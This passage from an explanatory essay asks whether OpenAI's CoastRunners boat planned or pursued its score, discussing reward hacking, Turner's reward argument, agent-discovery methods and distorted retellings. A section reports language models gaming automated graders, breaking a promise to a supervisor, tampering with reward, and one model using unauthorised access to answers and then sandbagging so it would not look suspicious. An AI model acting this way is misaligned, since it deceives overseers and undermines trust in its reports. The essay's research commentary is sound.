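Suppose that $p$ is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate. If it can handle goals of 51 stages, the error is at most about 0.11. For an agent that can handle only two stages, the limit is about 0.75, which is useless because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its first action reveals something about the odds. Enough choices of this kind pin down the probabilities.

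The boat could not be tested in this way because, as far as the records show, its network took in the screen and learned one task, with no input for a different goal. Its preference for the lagoon reveals very little about how the game works. In the invented example, the loop was worth 6.4 and the course 4.5, but the boat would make the same choice if the course were worth 2 or 6. CoastRunners also breaks other assumptions. A single picture may not show when a missing target will return, a boat that has finished the race can't go back, and the starter agent picks its keys partly at random.

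Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent may need no world model to be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, because its choices can be the same whatever the probabilities of their outcomes. The boat was probably not limited to such goals, since training with a discount of 0.99 gives weight to points many steps ahead. Neither this result nor the main theorem settles whether the boat contained a model. Even an agent that meets all the main theorem's conditions need not plan, because the proof shows that its policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to choose actions.

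### The boat's conditions compared with Sokoban's

Whether the boat is likely to have learned to plan therefore depends on how closely its training resembled that of the networks that did.

| Condition | Sokoban networks | The boat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | One push can ruin the level | A crash usually costs only time |
| Variety | Up to 900,000 training levels | Apparently one course |
| Reward | Taking the first available point can block the rest | Nearby targets keep coming back |
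| Computation before each move | Three passes through three memory layers | Probably one pass through one |
| Memory | Laid out like the board | Probably 256 numbers with no fixed layout |
| Surroundings | Fully visible; only the player moves things | Rival boats, delays and hidden timing |

The most important difference between Sokoban and CoastRunners is probably how much a mistake affects the result. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper examines Sokoban levels that the network solved only with extra thinking time. Without that time, the network placed the first box about four steps too early and could then get stuck. Training on Sokoban therefore creates a strong incentive to look ahead. The incentive was much weaker in CoastRunners, where OpenAI's boat caught fire and hit other boats but still outscored normal racing. The main exception is leaving the lagoon, because the boat might not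 be able to return quickly.

Variety matters because a network can't memorise the answers to hundreds of thousands of puzzles. Guez and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 levels. The large DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, while a smaller DRC's was 33.5 points lower. So how well a network generalises depends on its design as well as on the variety of its training. None of these experiments used a single level, so they don't show what would happen on one fixed course.

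Frequent reward is a weaker argument against planning than it seems. Sokoban also gives a point for each box placed on a target, though it takes the point back if the box leaves, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports evidence of planning in Mini PacMan, where the player earns points for each piece of food. In the lagoon, however, the nearest targets are usually the right ones to take, so a boat that steered for them would do well and gain little from comparing routes.

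Repeated computation doesn't seem to be essential either. The same study found evidence of planning in a DRC that made only one pass per move, and in a ResNet. The board-like layout may matter more, since it lets a network extend a path from each square to the next. A boat with a plain memory would have to learn its own way of representing places, but it could spread its calculations over many steps. A lap took 51 steps in the worked example, more than enough time for the kind of plan a DRC forms in its first few moves.

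The amount of training is another reason for doubt. In the 2024 study, most of the benefit from thinking time developed over the first 70 million training steps. At five steps a second, 16 copies of the starter agent would need about ten days to collect that many. OpenAI's agent reached the full score in Neon Race in about twelve hours, or roughly 3.5 million steps at that rate. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the boat may have trained for longer or with more copies, and planning might emerge with less training in a simpler game.

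These differences make it unlikely that the boat compared the lagoon with the race as it played. A reflex could earn most of the points, and the network it probably used was poorly suited to planning routes. The case against shorter look-ahead is weaker. Predicting where a rival will be in half a second would help the boat reach the next target, and training could have strengthened that prediction without teaching the network to compare routes.

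The argument also relies on networks that researchers chose because the networks already behaved like planners, in a game chosen because it demands planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan. A more direct test would be to train copies of the starter agent on a boat game, some on one course and others on thousands, and then look for routes in their memories. If even the copies trained on one course represented the way out of the lagoon while they circled, the comparison with Sokoban would be misleading.

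## Whether the boat was pursuing the score

Even people who think the boat only reacted to the screen may describe it as trying to maximise its score. Dharna and colleagues, for example, write that human players can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind, whereas algorithms "are simply trying to maximize their score". Such wording could mean that training selected for score, that the boat's behaviour earned a high score, or that the trained network represented the score in some way and acted to raise it. The evidence is strong for the claim about training, fairly good for the one about behaviour and almost absent for the one about the network.

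### Three meanings of "it maximised its score"

Training almost certainly selected for score, because OpenAI used points as the reward and any method it is likely to have used would have strengthened behaviour that earned points. This describes how training shaped the weights, so it would be true even if the trained agent had played badly.

OpenAI's report also supports the claim that the behaviour scored highly, since the loop earned more than a normal race and 20 per cent more than the human average. "Maximised" is still too strong, because nobody has ruled out a route that earns more.

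Showing that the network pursued the score requires different evidence that something inside it represented points and that its choice of keys depended on that representation. If the boat was built like OpenAI's starter agent, its network never received the reward as an input and may not have been able to read the digits on the screen.

The starter agent's critic estimates the return and shares most of its layers with the policy, so the network does contain an estimate of future points. A researcher who looked inside might well find activity that rises as the boat nears a target. That would not show that the boat was pursuing the score, because the program doesn't use the critic when it picks a key. In CoinRun, the agent ran straight past the spot where its critic's estimate was highest.

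Pursuing the score is also different from planning. A boat could plan by comparing how many targets lie along each route, without representing points.

The same ambiguity affects other well-known exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game whose aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. They may have been pursuing points, but they would have done the same if training had only made them good at fighting whatever was nearby.

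### Turner's argument

In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. On his account, the training algorithm uses reward to change the network. He suggested replacing the pleasant-sounding word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

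In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens its responses to those things. Turner asks why the robot would want to seize the button if it later learned what the button does, given that training has never strengthened a choice it made in order to get the button pressed.

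The boat is a simpler case because it probably had no way of representing its own training. In a policy-gradient update, the reward affects only how much the probability of a key press in a given situation rises or falls. Training therefore leaves at most an attraction to targets, or a tendency to make certain turns in certain places.

Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but he later corrected this because it isn't true in general. Training could therefore have given the boat a score detector that it didn't start with. It is hard to see how the detector would have helped, though, since the digits show how many points the boat already has, not where the next target is. A change in the digits might have indicated that the boat had just hit something, which could help with timing, but a network can use the digits for timing without acting to make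 them rise.

Some mathematical results guarantee that certain learning methods will eventually find the policy with the highest return, but they don't show that the boat was pursuing the score. Turner argues that real training doesn't meet their conditions, which include trying everything. If people learned that way, he says, they would all end up crossing the world to take cocaine. The boat can have tried only a tiny part of what is possible in CoastRunners. The guarantees also cover only how much reward a policy earns, so a boat with the best possible score might still contain nothing more than a good response to each picture.

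An experiment could help distinguish between the boat's possible aims by adding dummy targets that look real but earn no points, and a patch of plain water where the score rises for no visible reason.

| What the boat has learned | Dummy targets | Patch of plain water |
|---|---|---|
| To make certain turns in certain places | Ignores them unless they lie on its path | Ignores it |
| To approach targets | Keeps hitting them | Ignores it |
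| To raise the score | Gives up on them after a few hits | Returns to it after finding it by chance |

With its weights frozen, the boat could look like a score-seeker only if it could read the score and remember where the score had risen. A boat that kept hitting the dummy targets might therefore just be unable to tell that they gave no points. If the boat kept returning to the empty patch, its behavior would be much harder to explain by an attraction to targets.

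### Replies to Turner

Several researchers replied that specialists were not making the mistake. One pointed out that "Risks from Learned Optimization" had distinguished in 2019 between the training objective and any objective the trained network might have. Turner answered that few people had fully absorbed the distinction, and that he had made the mistake himself while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning. His essay opens with a standard textbook's definition of the field as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

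The textbook definition reasonably describes the algorithm's job. Another commenter therefore proposed separating what the algorithm optimises from what the policy optimises, and not discussing what "the agent" optimises, because "the agent" could mean either. This removes much of the disagreement about the boat. The algorithm optimised the score, and nobody has tested whether the policy did.

A more substantial reply is that training should favour networks that aim at reward. Because training selects for reward, a network that understands its situation well will tend to do better by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In CoastRunners, hitting a target raised the score every time, apart from any errors in reading the score. A boat that chased targets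 would have earned as much as one that chased points, so training would not have favoured the one that chased points, which would also have needed some way to represent them. The reply has more force where chasing reward earns more than chasing what usually accompanies it, and where the network knows enough to notice the difference.

Another writer accepted Turner's claim about trained networks but added that the people who develop learning methods do pursue reward. They design, compare and discard methods partly based on how much reward the resulting policies earn, though they also care about cost and how widely a method works. This fits CoastRunners fairly well, since OpenAI had put the game in a benchmark and was using the score to judge its agents. If the team had looked only at the scores, the boat would have seemed a success. But even the team was pursuing the score only as a stand-in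 for good racing.

Turner's harshest critic called the essay harmful because its claim covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. The critic argued that reward is the target for humans and for language models, and that this is why language models exploit their reward. Turner had himself added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. If OpenAI used A3C, which is also such a method, the objection doesn't undermine his account of the boat. But networks trained this way have learned to plan in Sokoban, and a learned planner could in principle aim at points, so the use of A3C wouldn't rule out that the boat was pursuing the score.

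The unknown training method matters more here than it did for the question of planning. If OpenAI had used deep Q-learning, the program would usually have pressed the key with the highest estimated future points. It would then be fair to say that the boat chose its keys by expected score, although the estimates would have been learned during training.

### Exploiting the score and wanting the reward

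People have asked Turner whether the frequent "reward hacking" of language models proves him wrong. In a later essay, he replies that the phrase covers two things, and he traces the confusion to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to do something that the reward function scores highly. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about.

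The boat's loop is specification gaming by this definition, because the boat earned its points by hitting real targets under the game's own rules. On Universe, the reward came from a separate network that read the score off the screen. A boat optimizing the reward might instead have found a position where smoke or another boat made that network misread the digits. No account describes anything like this.

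Turner supports his view with an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead the language model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which is good evidence that it had little interest in tampering. The result is weaker evidence about whether models choose ordinary actions because those actions earn reward, and Turner acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable test for that.

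Turner has retracted one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that a system will not have learned about reward early in training, so it will have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has already learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

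Turner's argument still looks sound for the boat, although he retracted it for language models. The boat's network probably began with random weights, or at most with training to imitate human key presses, and neither would have given it a concept of reward.

He has also specified what would prove his prediction wrong. A published study would have to show a system that, given a clear choice between completing the task and getting more reward, chooses the reward. The system would have to do so more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, after standard training, and would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The boat took points instead of finishing the race, but it does not meet the last condition because it left the scoring system alone.

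### Which system adapts?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to identify a system's goals by experiment, without looking inside it. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

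Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. Its switch is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

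Kenton and colleagues conclude that, by this test, a trained policy is not in general an agent, because its weights are frozen after training and it won't adapt. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different world.

Only the combination of policy and training responds to a change in the loop's value. In the invented numbers for the boat, the loop had a discounted return of 6.4, and following the course had a return of 4.5. If OpenAI halved the points for the lagoon's targets, the loop's return would fall to 3.2. With continued training, the simple one-weight policy would need about 200 updates to reduce its probability of looping from 0.9 to 0.1. With frozen weights, the probability would stay at 0.9 however long the boat played.

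The frozen boat does respond to some changes, such as a bump from a rival. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change within one episode from a lasting change in how the world works, made so that the system can learn about it. A boat that steers back after a collision is applying its old rule to a new picture, so steering back would not count as adapting the rule.

Their method can also distinguish what a system values for its own sake from what is only useful to it. The investigator cuts the link between something and its later effects, then checks whether the system still responds to changes in it. In the boat's case, key presses led to hits on targets, hits raised the score, and a separate network read the score and passed on the reward:

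- If hits no longer raised the score, training would stop responding to where the targets were.
- If the score reader received a fixed picture, training would stop responding to the rules for awarding points.
- If someone changed how the reader's output became a reward, training would still respond, because nothing comes between the reward and the updates.

The policy and its training together therefore aimed at the reward number, and hitting targets and raising the score were means to it. An investigator who left the score reader out of the model would have identified the score as the goal instead. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

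"Discovering Agents" also analyses an actor and a critic as separate agents. In its simplified version, the critic predicts the reward for each action and aims only to be accurate, while the actor aims only to follow the critic's advice. Neither has the reward as its goal, but together they act to increase it. The starter agent matches this version only loosely, because its critic gives one estimate for each situation and its actor also learns from the rewards that follow. The analysis still shows how a training system can be directed at the score when none of its components is.

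As with devaluation, the frozen boat's failure on this test would not prove that its network had no goal, since the network might never have learned about the new points. But a policy with a memory might learn about a change during an episode and adapt without any new training. The boat's policy probably had a memory, but if the points rule was always the same in training, training would not have rewarded this kind of adaptation.

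### Language models that reason about their scorer

Jack Clark has compared today's language models to the boat, but some of them provide a kind of evidence that the boat could not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In some of the examples chosen for publication, the model worked out what an automated grader would reward and did that instead of what the user had asked for. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

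This is much closer to pursuing a score than anything on record about the boat, because a description of the scorer appears in the model's reasoning before the action. Such text is still uncertain evidence of motive. Turner lists four things that a sentence about getting higher reward might reflect:

- loose wording for doing well;
- a habit, picked up from human writing, of talking the way AIs supposedly talk;
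- a belief that reward will help with some other goal;
- a desire for reward itself.

A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. In tests designed to reveal grader-directed behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so they took some of those actions without writing any such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues add that even when the reasoning is present, it often doesn't clearly match the final action.

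They therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can complete the work only by breaking that promise.

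| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Setting the grader against OpenAI's leadership matters because a model whose documents described only the grader might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing and changed its behaviour to please them. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

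The exact size of the effect is uncertain. After reading the documents, both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, using preferences about coding style. The method usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. The growth in sensitivity between the early and late versions of o3 is more convincing than any single percentage, particularly since it also appeared in a second test of honesty.

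These results don't directly contradict Turner, whose claim concerns only systems that primarily want the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the findings suggest that Turner's distinction between gaming a specification and pursuing reward may be less stable in language models. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models the increase was smaller, from 2 points to 15.

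Nobody could run this experiment on the boat in the same form. Language models were trained on text about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning began, so the documents could change their beliefs. As far as the records show, the boat's network received only the screen, and nothing on it showed that another program was reading the score.

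## How retellings changed the story

People usually learn about the boat from a brief account in a book, talk or paper. These accounts are too short to explain the training method, so a reader's idea of how the boat worked depends heavily on the verbs. The footage fits both "learned to circle", which suggests a process that was over before the recording began, and "wanted the points", which suggests something going on inside the boat as it turned.

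The accounts discussed here date from 2016 to 2026. They are only a selection, so they illustrate how a retelling can go wrong or right, but not how often either happens.

### Purpose in the original post

Clark and Amodei were already using the language of purpose in OpenAI's post of December 2016, before later writers retold the story. They write that the agent "finds" the lagoon and is "timing its movement" to meet the targets. In their introduction, they warn that a badly specified reward can encourage an agent to "subvert its environment" by putting reward signals above "other measures of success". They also ask for algorithms that don't attempt this, and for goals that agents can't misinterpret.

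Some of this is too strong if taken literally. An agent can put one measure of success above others only if it has at least two, and the post mentions training on only one, points. An agent can misinterpret a goal only if it receives some statement of it, but the training algorithm received only a number, and the network probably didn't receive even that. "Subvert" suggests tampering, but the boat hit real targets under the game's own rules.

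In the same post, Clark and Amodei also use wording that places the cause in the game's layout and the agent's training. They write that the targets "were laid out in such a way" that an agent could score highly without finishing, and that the odd behaviour appeared "when we trained an RL agent". They suggest that a very small amount of human feedback during training might have prevented the circling.

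Even "finds" is fairly harmless in context. The sentence describes a recording in the present tense, and "finds" can simply mean that the boat reaches the lagoon, which it does. A reader can also take the word to mean that training led the boat there, or that the boat worked out the lagoon's advantages. Clark and Amodei did not need to choose between these readings because they were writing about reward design.

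### The game, the points and the targets

Two of the accounts wrongly call CoastRunners an Atari game. One is Broadview Press' *Case Study* (September 2025), which accompanies a book on the value alignment problem. The other is by Dharna and colleagues (August 2026), who also list CoastRunners among the games of the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard Atari set. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's Universe platform offered both Atari games and browser games like CoastRunners.

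Calling CoastRunners an Atari game is a trivial mistake for most purposes, but it affects how readers explain the boat's behaviour. A memorised list of key presses could do well in the original Atari games but was unlikely to work in CoastRunners, so a reader who thinks it was an Atari game will overestimate the chance that the boat was following such a list. The same reader might also assume that anyone could repeat the experiment with standard software.

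The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat as *Incident 65*. As of August 2026, the official page had only a short description of an agent that did not act as intended to complete a video game. A test copy of the website has a longer description, in which CoastRunners is "a plane racing game" and the AI "flew circles around an island collecting extra before proceeding".

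Calling the boat a plane is a mistake, but the phrase "before proceeding" is more misleading because OpenAI's boat circled instead of finishing the race. An agent that collected extra points and then went on would have needed something to make it stop, perhaps a sense that it had enough. That would at least hint that it switched between aims, and the original post contains no such hint. The official page doesn't show the longer text, so readers of the public entry won't see either mistake.

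The official page also contains a smaller error. One set of labels, marked as classified by machine, lists the timing of the problem as "Post-deployment", although nobody had deployed the boat. The game was part of an internal OpenAI benchmark.

Accounts also differ over where the reward came from. In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. Designers normally add shaping rewards to a separate reward for reaching the goal, so the phrase suggests that OpenAI's researchers added points to a reward for finishing. According to OpenAI, the points came with the game, and the team assumed they would reflect good racing. Dharna and colleagues give an impression similar to DeepMind's when they write that the game gives "additional points" for hitting pylons, though they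 also explain that researchers conventionally used the in-game score as the reward. Broadview Press names the wrong console but correctly attributes the reward to the game's "built-in scoring function".

In the March 2021 80,000 Hours podcast *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the writer Brian Christian describes a true case of shaping. Danish researchers in the 1990s trained a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. A reward for arriving was too rare to learn from, so they added rewards for progress towards the destination, but no penalty for riding away. The program rode in circles as fast as it could, collecting points on the half of each circle that led towards the destination. The researchers had designed the extra reward and could fix it by subtracting points on the way back. The CoastRunners team, by contrast, used a scoring system that somebody else had written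 for human players.

"Shaping reward" is still defensible as shorthand. The targets lie along the route, so their points act as a shaping reward if finishing is the real task. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to explain why such rewards can change which behaviour scores best, and their explanation holds no matter who wrote the rule. The term is misleading only if a reader concludes that deleting the extra points would have left a working reward for racing. OpenAI's post mentions no other reward.

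Retellings have called the targets widgets, blocks, pylons and power-ups, but these names don't affect the argument. The number of targets matters a little more. In his October 2025 speech, Clark recalled a single barrel, but the post has three targets. The boat would only need to turn back to the same place to hit one barrel, whereas hitting three targets in order looks more like planning, although training can produce that too.

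### How the fire became a method

In the 2016 post, the fire is a mishap. The agent gets its high score "despite" catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. Christian's book, *The Alignment Problem* (2020), describes the scene more vividly, but the fire is still an accident. The boat hits a stone quay and its motor catches fire, the spray puts the flames out, and then the boat hits a tugboat and catches fire again. Broadview Press also treats the fire as a setback that didn't prevent the high score. Krakovna and colleagues leave the fire out, and their explanation is just as good without it.

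In his speech to a conference in Berkeley, Clark described the fire as having a purpose. He said the boat would drive through the barrel, swerve sharply, hit the walls and set itself alight "so it could run over the high score barrel again". He added that the boat "was willing to keep setting itself on fire" as long as it achieved its goal of a high score.

"So it could" implies that the fire helped the boat, and "willing" implies that the boat accepted the fire as a harm. The original "despite" implies neither. Fire would help if, for example, the game restarted a burnt-out boat in a convenient place. That is possible, but nothing in the 2016 post suggests it.

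The boat could have accepted the fire as a trade-off only if it registered burning as something bad. As far as the post shows, the reward counted only points, so fire could affect training only by reducing the boat's score. If a fire slowed the boat by a second or two on each lap, training would have slightly discouraged the collisions that caused it. If the fire didn't slow the boat, training would have had no effect on those collisions either way. In both cases, the reward included no measure of damage or danger for the boat to weigh against its score. Human viewers know what burning means and see a sacrifice, but the network may have computed nothing that corresponds to one.

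Timing the laps in a long enough recording could test part of this. If the boat returned to the targets sooner on laps when it caught fire than on other laps, "so it could" would at least describe a real benefit. If it took longer, the original "despite" would be right. None of the accounts gives these timings.

Clark's speech is careful at first. He says that "the agent piloted a boat", which distinguishes the trained network from the vehicle on the screen. A few lines later, he describes the boat itself as willing and as having a goal. He was speaking about his fears, nearly nine years after the event, and nobody would expect a technical description there. But because he co-wrote the original post, readers may take his wording as a first-hand account of how the boat worked.

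### Who found the loophole

A New York Times report of August 2017 described the boat as "far too interested" in green widgets. This phrase attributes the behavior to the boat's state while it plays rather than to its training. "Far too" also implies that less interest would have been right, which is true only relative to what the researchers had hoped for. The points came from the widgets, so no amount of attention to them was excessive when judged by the score.

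Christian's book mixes the language of planning with the language of training. He writes that the machine "found a loophole" and that its strategy was nearly perfect from "the computer's perspective". But he also writes that the boat "had settled on this", which means the strategy was found before the scene Amodei is watching. Christian attributes the behaviour to a designer's old mistake, "rewarding A, while hoping for B", and in his account Amodei understands it only when he looks at the reward.

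An online summary of the book, *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, loses this order of events. It says that Amodei "watches an AI-controlled boat in a video game discover" a degenerate way to maximise its reward. In the book, the boat has already settled into its routine when he sees it. If Amodei had watched a boat with fixed weights come upon the lagoon for the first time, compare it with the race and stay, that would be striking evidence of planning. The summary was probably only meant to compress two pages into a sentence, not to make that claim, but it reads as if Amodei saw the discovery happen, and nobody is known to have seen it.

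Broadview Press writes that the agent "discovered that it could remain" in the lagoon. This wording implies that the agent learned a fact about what was possible, which is more than finding the lagoon by drifting into it. A planner might represent such a fact, but a boat acting on reflex would remain in the lagoon without representing remaining as an option.

The AI Incident Database's page on the boat gives two labels that suggest different explanations. One is "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer intended, which places the problem in how people set the task. The other, assigned by a program, is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The program had to choose from a fixed list of categories, but a researcher who counts the incidents in that category will still count the boat as a case of an AI with its own goals.

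Dharna and colleagues write that algorithms "are simply trying to maximize their score", which could refer to the training method or the trained network. Their comparison with human players encourages the second reading because it treats the algorithm as a player with one goal, while a person has several.

Dharna and colleagues' quotation from the 2016 post also differs slightly from the original. Clark and Amodei wrote that they had assumed "the score the player earned" would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The block quotation has "the score the agent earned", with no mark to show the change. The original assumption was that the game's points would be a fair measure of racing, whoever was playing. The altered version sounds like a prediction about the agent. The difference is small, but in their introduction Dharna and colleagues promise to verify the historical accuracy of their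 anecdotes and explain that block quotations show which words are the researchers' own.

Retellings changed another OpenAI story in a similar way. In a 2017 experiment, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be holding it. In its post, OpenAI described agents "adopting policies that trick the evaluators". Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool" the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues warn that optimisation can lead a model "to deceptively shape what that person sees". Training would have strengthened any pose that people mistook for a grasp, whether or not the network represented people's beliefs, though the word "deceptively" suggests that it did.

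### Wordings that leave the question open

Accurate descriptions of the boat can be short too. Dharna and colleagues give one a few lines after the sentence about trying to maximise a score. They write that training on a simple reward can lead to "the model learning a policy that fails at the game". They describe a change that happens during training and don't say how the finished policy chooses its keys.

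Krakovna and colleagues avoid the difficulty in a different way. They write that the reward "changed the optimal policy", which doesn't imply that the boat discovered anything. An optimal policy depends only on the game and its reward, so it would be the same if nobody had trained a boat. But a reader may assume that OpenAI's boat reached the optimum, or that someone had shown circling to be the best possible behaviour. Elsewhere in the post they write that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. That sentence correctly attributes the search to the learning algorithm, though they also praise "the ingenuity of the agent".

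Christian's bicycle story also keeps the time scale clear. The researchers "let it optimise", went away for a long weekend and returned to find the program riding in circles, so listeners would not think it had worked out the trick during one ride.

Dharna and colleagues describe a less famous case more carefully. In a method called PAIRED, one program sets tasks that should be easy for a first learner and hard for a second. When researchers tried it on a simulated robot, the task-setter pushed much harder on the second learner than on the first. Dharna and colleagues write that the task-setter "appeared to distinguish" the two, but that the researchers did not determine a complete mechanism. One possible explanation they give is that the learners had begun to visit different situations. A similarly careful account of the boat could say that it appeared to prefer the lagoon and that nobody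 determined how.

The table sets six of the accounts side by side.

| Account | Game | Source of the points | Targets | Fire | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | CoastRunners | The game's score | Three | A mishap | The agent "finds" the lagoon |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Coast Runners | A "shaping reward" | Green blocks, no number | Not mentioned | The reward "changed the optimal policy" |
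| Christian's book, 2020 | A boat race | Points, as a stand-in for winning | Power-ups, no number | A mishap, twice | The machine "found a loophole" |
| Broadview Press, 2025 | "Atari" | The game's own scoring | Targets, no number | A mishap | The agent "discovered that it could remain" |
| Clark, 2025 | A video game, not named | A "high-score barrel" | One | A means, and a price | The boat "was willing" |
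| Dharna and colleagues, 2026 | "Atari" | The in-game score | Three, in the quotation | A mishap, in the quotation | Algorithms are "trying"; the model learns a policy |

The changes are of very different importance:

- **Factual slips** include the Atari console, the plane, the single barrel, the "Post-deployment" label and the altered quotation. Anyone can correct them from the 2016 records. Most have no effect on the question of reflex or plan, but "before proceeding" and, to a lesser degree, "Atari" do.
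- **Harmless shorthand** includes the various names for the targets and the use of "the boat" for the network that steers it. "Shaping reward" belongs here too, as long as the reader knows that the points came with the game.
- **Wording that moves the discovery from training to the boat** includes "far too interested", "discovered that it could", "so it could" and "willing". Nobody can correct these from the records, because the records don't show what the network computed. The trouble with them is that they answer a question which is still open.

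Reporting the facts accurately and choosing verbs carefully seem to be separate skills. Broadview Press correctly identifies the source of the points but, less carefully, says the agent discovered a possibility. Krakovna and colleagues describe the source of the points loosely, though they are precise about what the points changed. Dharna and colleagues name the wrong console and alter a quotation, yet they give one of the clearest descriptions of what training did.

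### One sentence, three verbs

The verb's effect is easiest to see when nothing else changes. Each of these sentences could caption OpenAI's recording.

| Caption | When the discovery seems to happen | What a reader would expect on an unfamiliar course |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the game's score produced a policy that circles in the lagoon. | Before the recorded run | Nothing definite; the boat may just carry over its old responses |
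| The boat learned to circle in the lagoon. | Before the run, or possibly during it | Probably more circling, perhaps after some practice |
| The boat realised that circling in the lagoon would earn more than racing. | During play | The boat will look for the most profitable spot and go there |

The third caption implies at least three things that the film can't support: that the boat represented what racing would earn, that it compared this with what circling would earn, and that the comparison decided the next key press. An engineer who believed this caption would worry about releasing the boat on a new course without further training, while one who read the first caption would want to see what the policy did there before worrying.

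Most writers would choose the second caption, and it needs only a small correction. "During training, the boat learned to circle in the lagoon" is plain English, puts the discovery at the right time, and leaves open whether the boat learned a set of reactions or a way of comparing routes.

The first caption also leaves open whether the boat acted on a reflex or a plan, although its dry tone may suggest a simple mechanism. Training also produced the Sokoban networks that form and revise plans, so "produced a policy" doesn't imply a reflex. Changing "realised" to "mindlessly repeated" would replace one untested claim with another.

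Clark recalls what Amodei said "at the time he found this behavior", but training had arrived at the loop before Amodei noticed it. Both events can be called discoveries, but only Amodei's certainly involved understanding that the boat could score points without pursuing the race. A retelling that merges the two can also easily credit the boat with Amodei's insight.

### The defence of goal language

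The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing machines in terms of what they want, an approach he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what a sensible agent with them would do, and predicts that the system will do it. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Tracing its circuits to predict its next move would be hopeless, but an opponent can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and will notice a good move. For Dennett, such a description is justified if it predicts well, and it doesn't require the machine to have anything like human feelings.

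"It wants points" predicts the boat's behavior well in its familiar lagoon. Someone who knew only that phrase and the layout of the targets could foresee that the boat would ignore the finish line, come back after a collision and keep circling until the game ended. If the network resembled OpenAI's starter agent, the full alternative is a calculation with millions of weights, so writers with only one paragraph have good reason to prefer the phrase.

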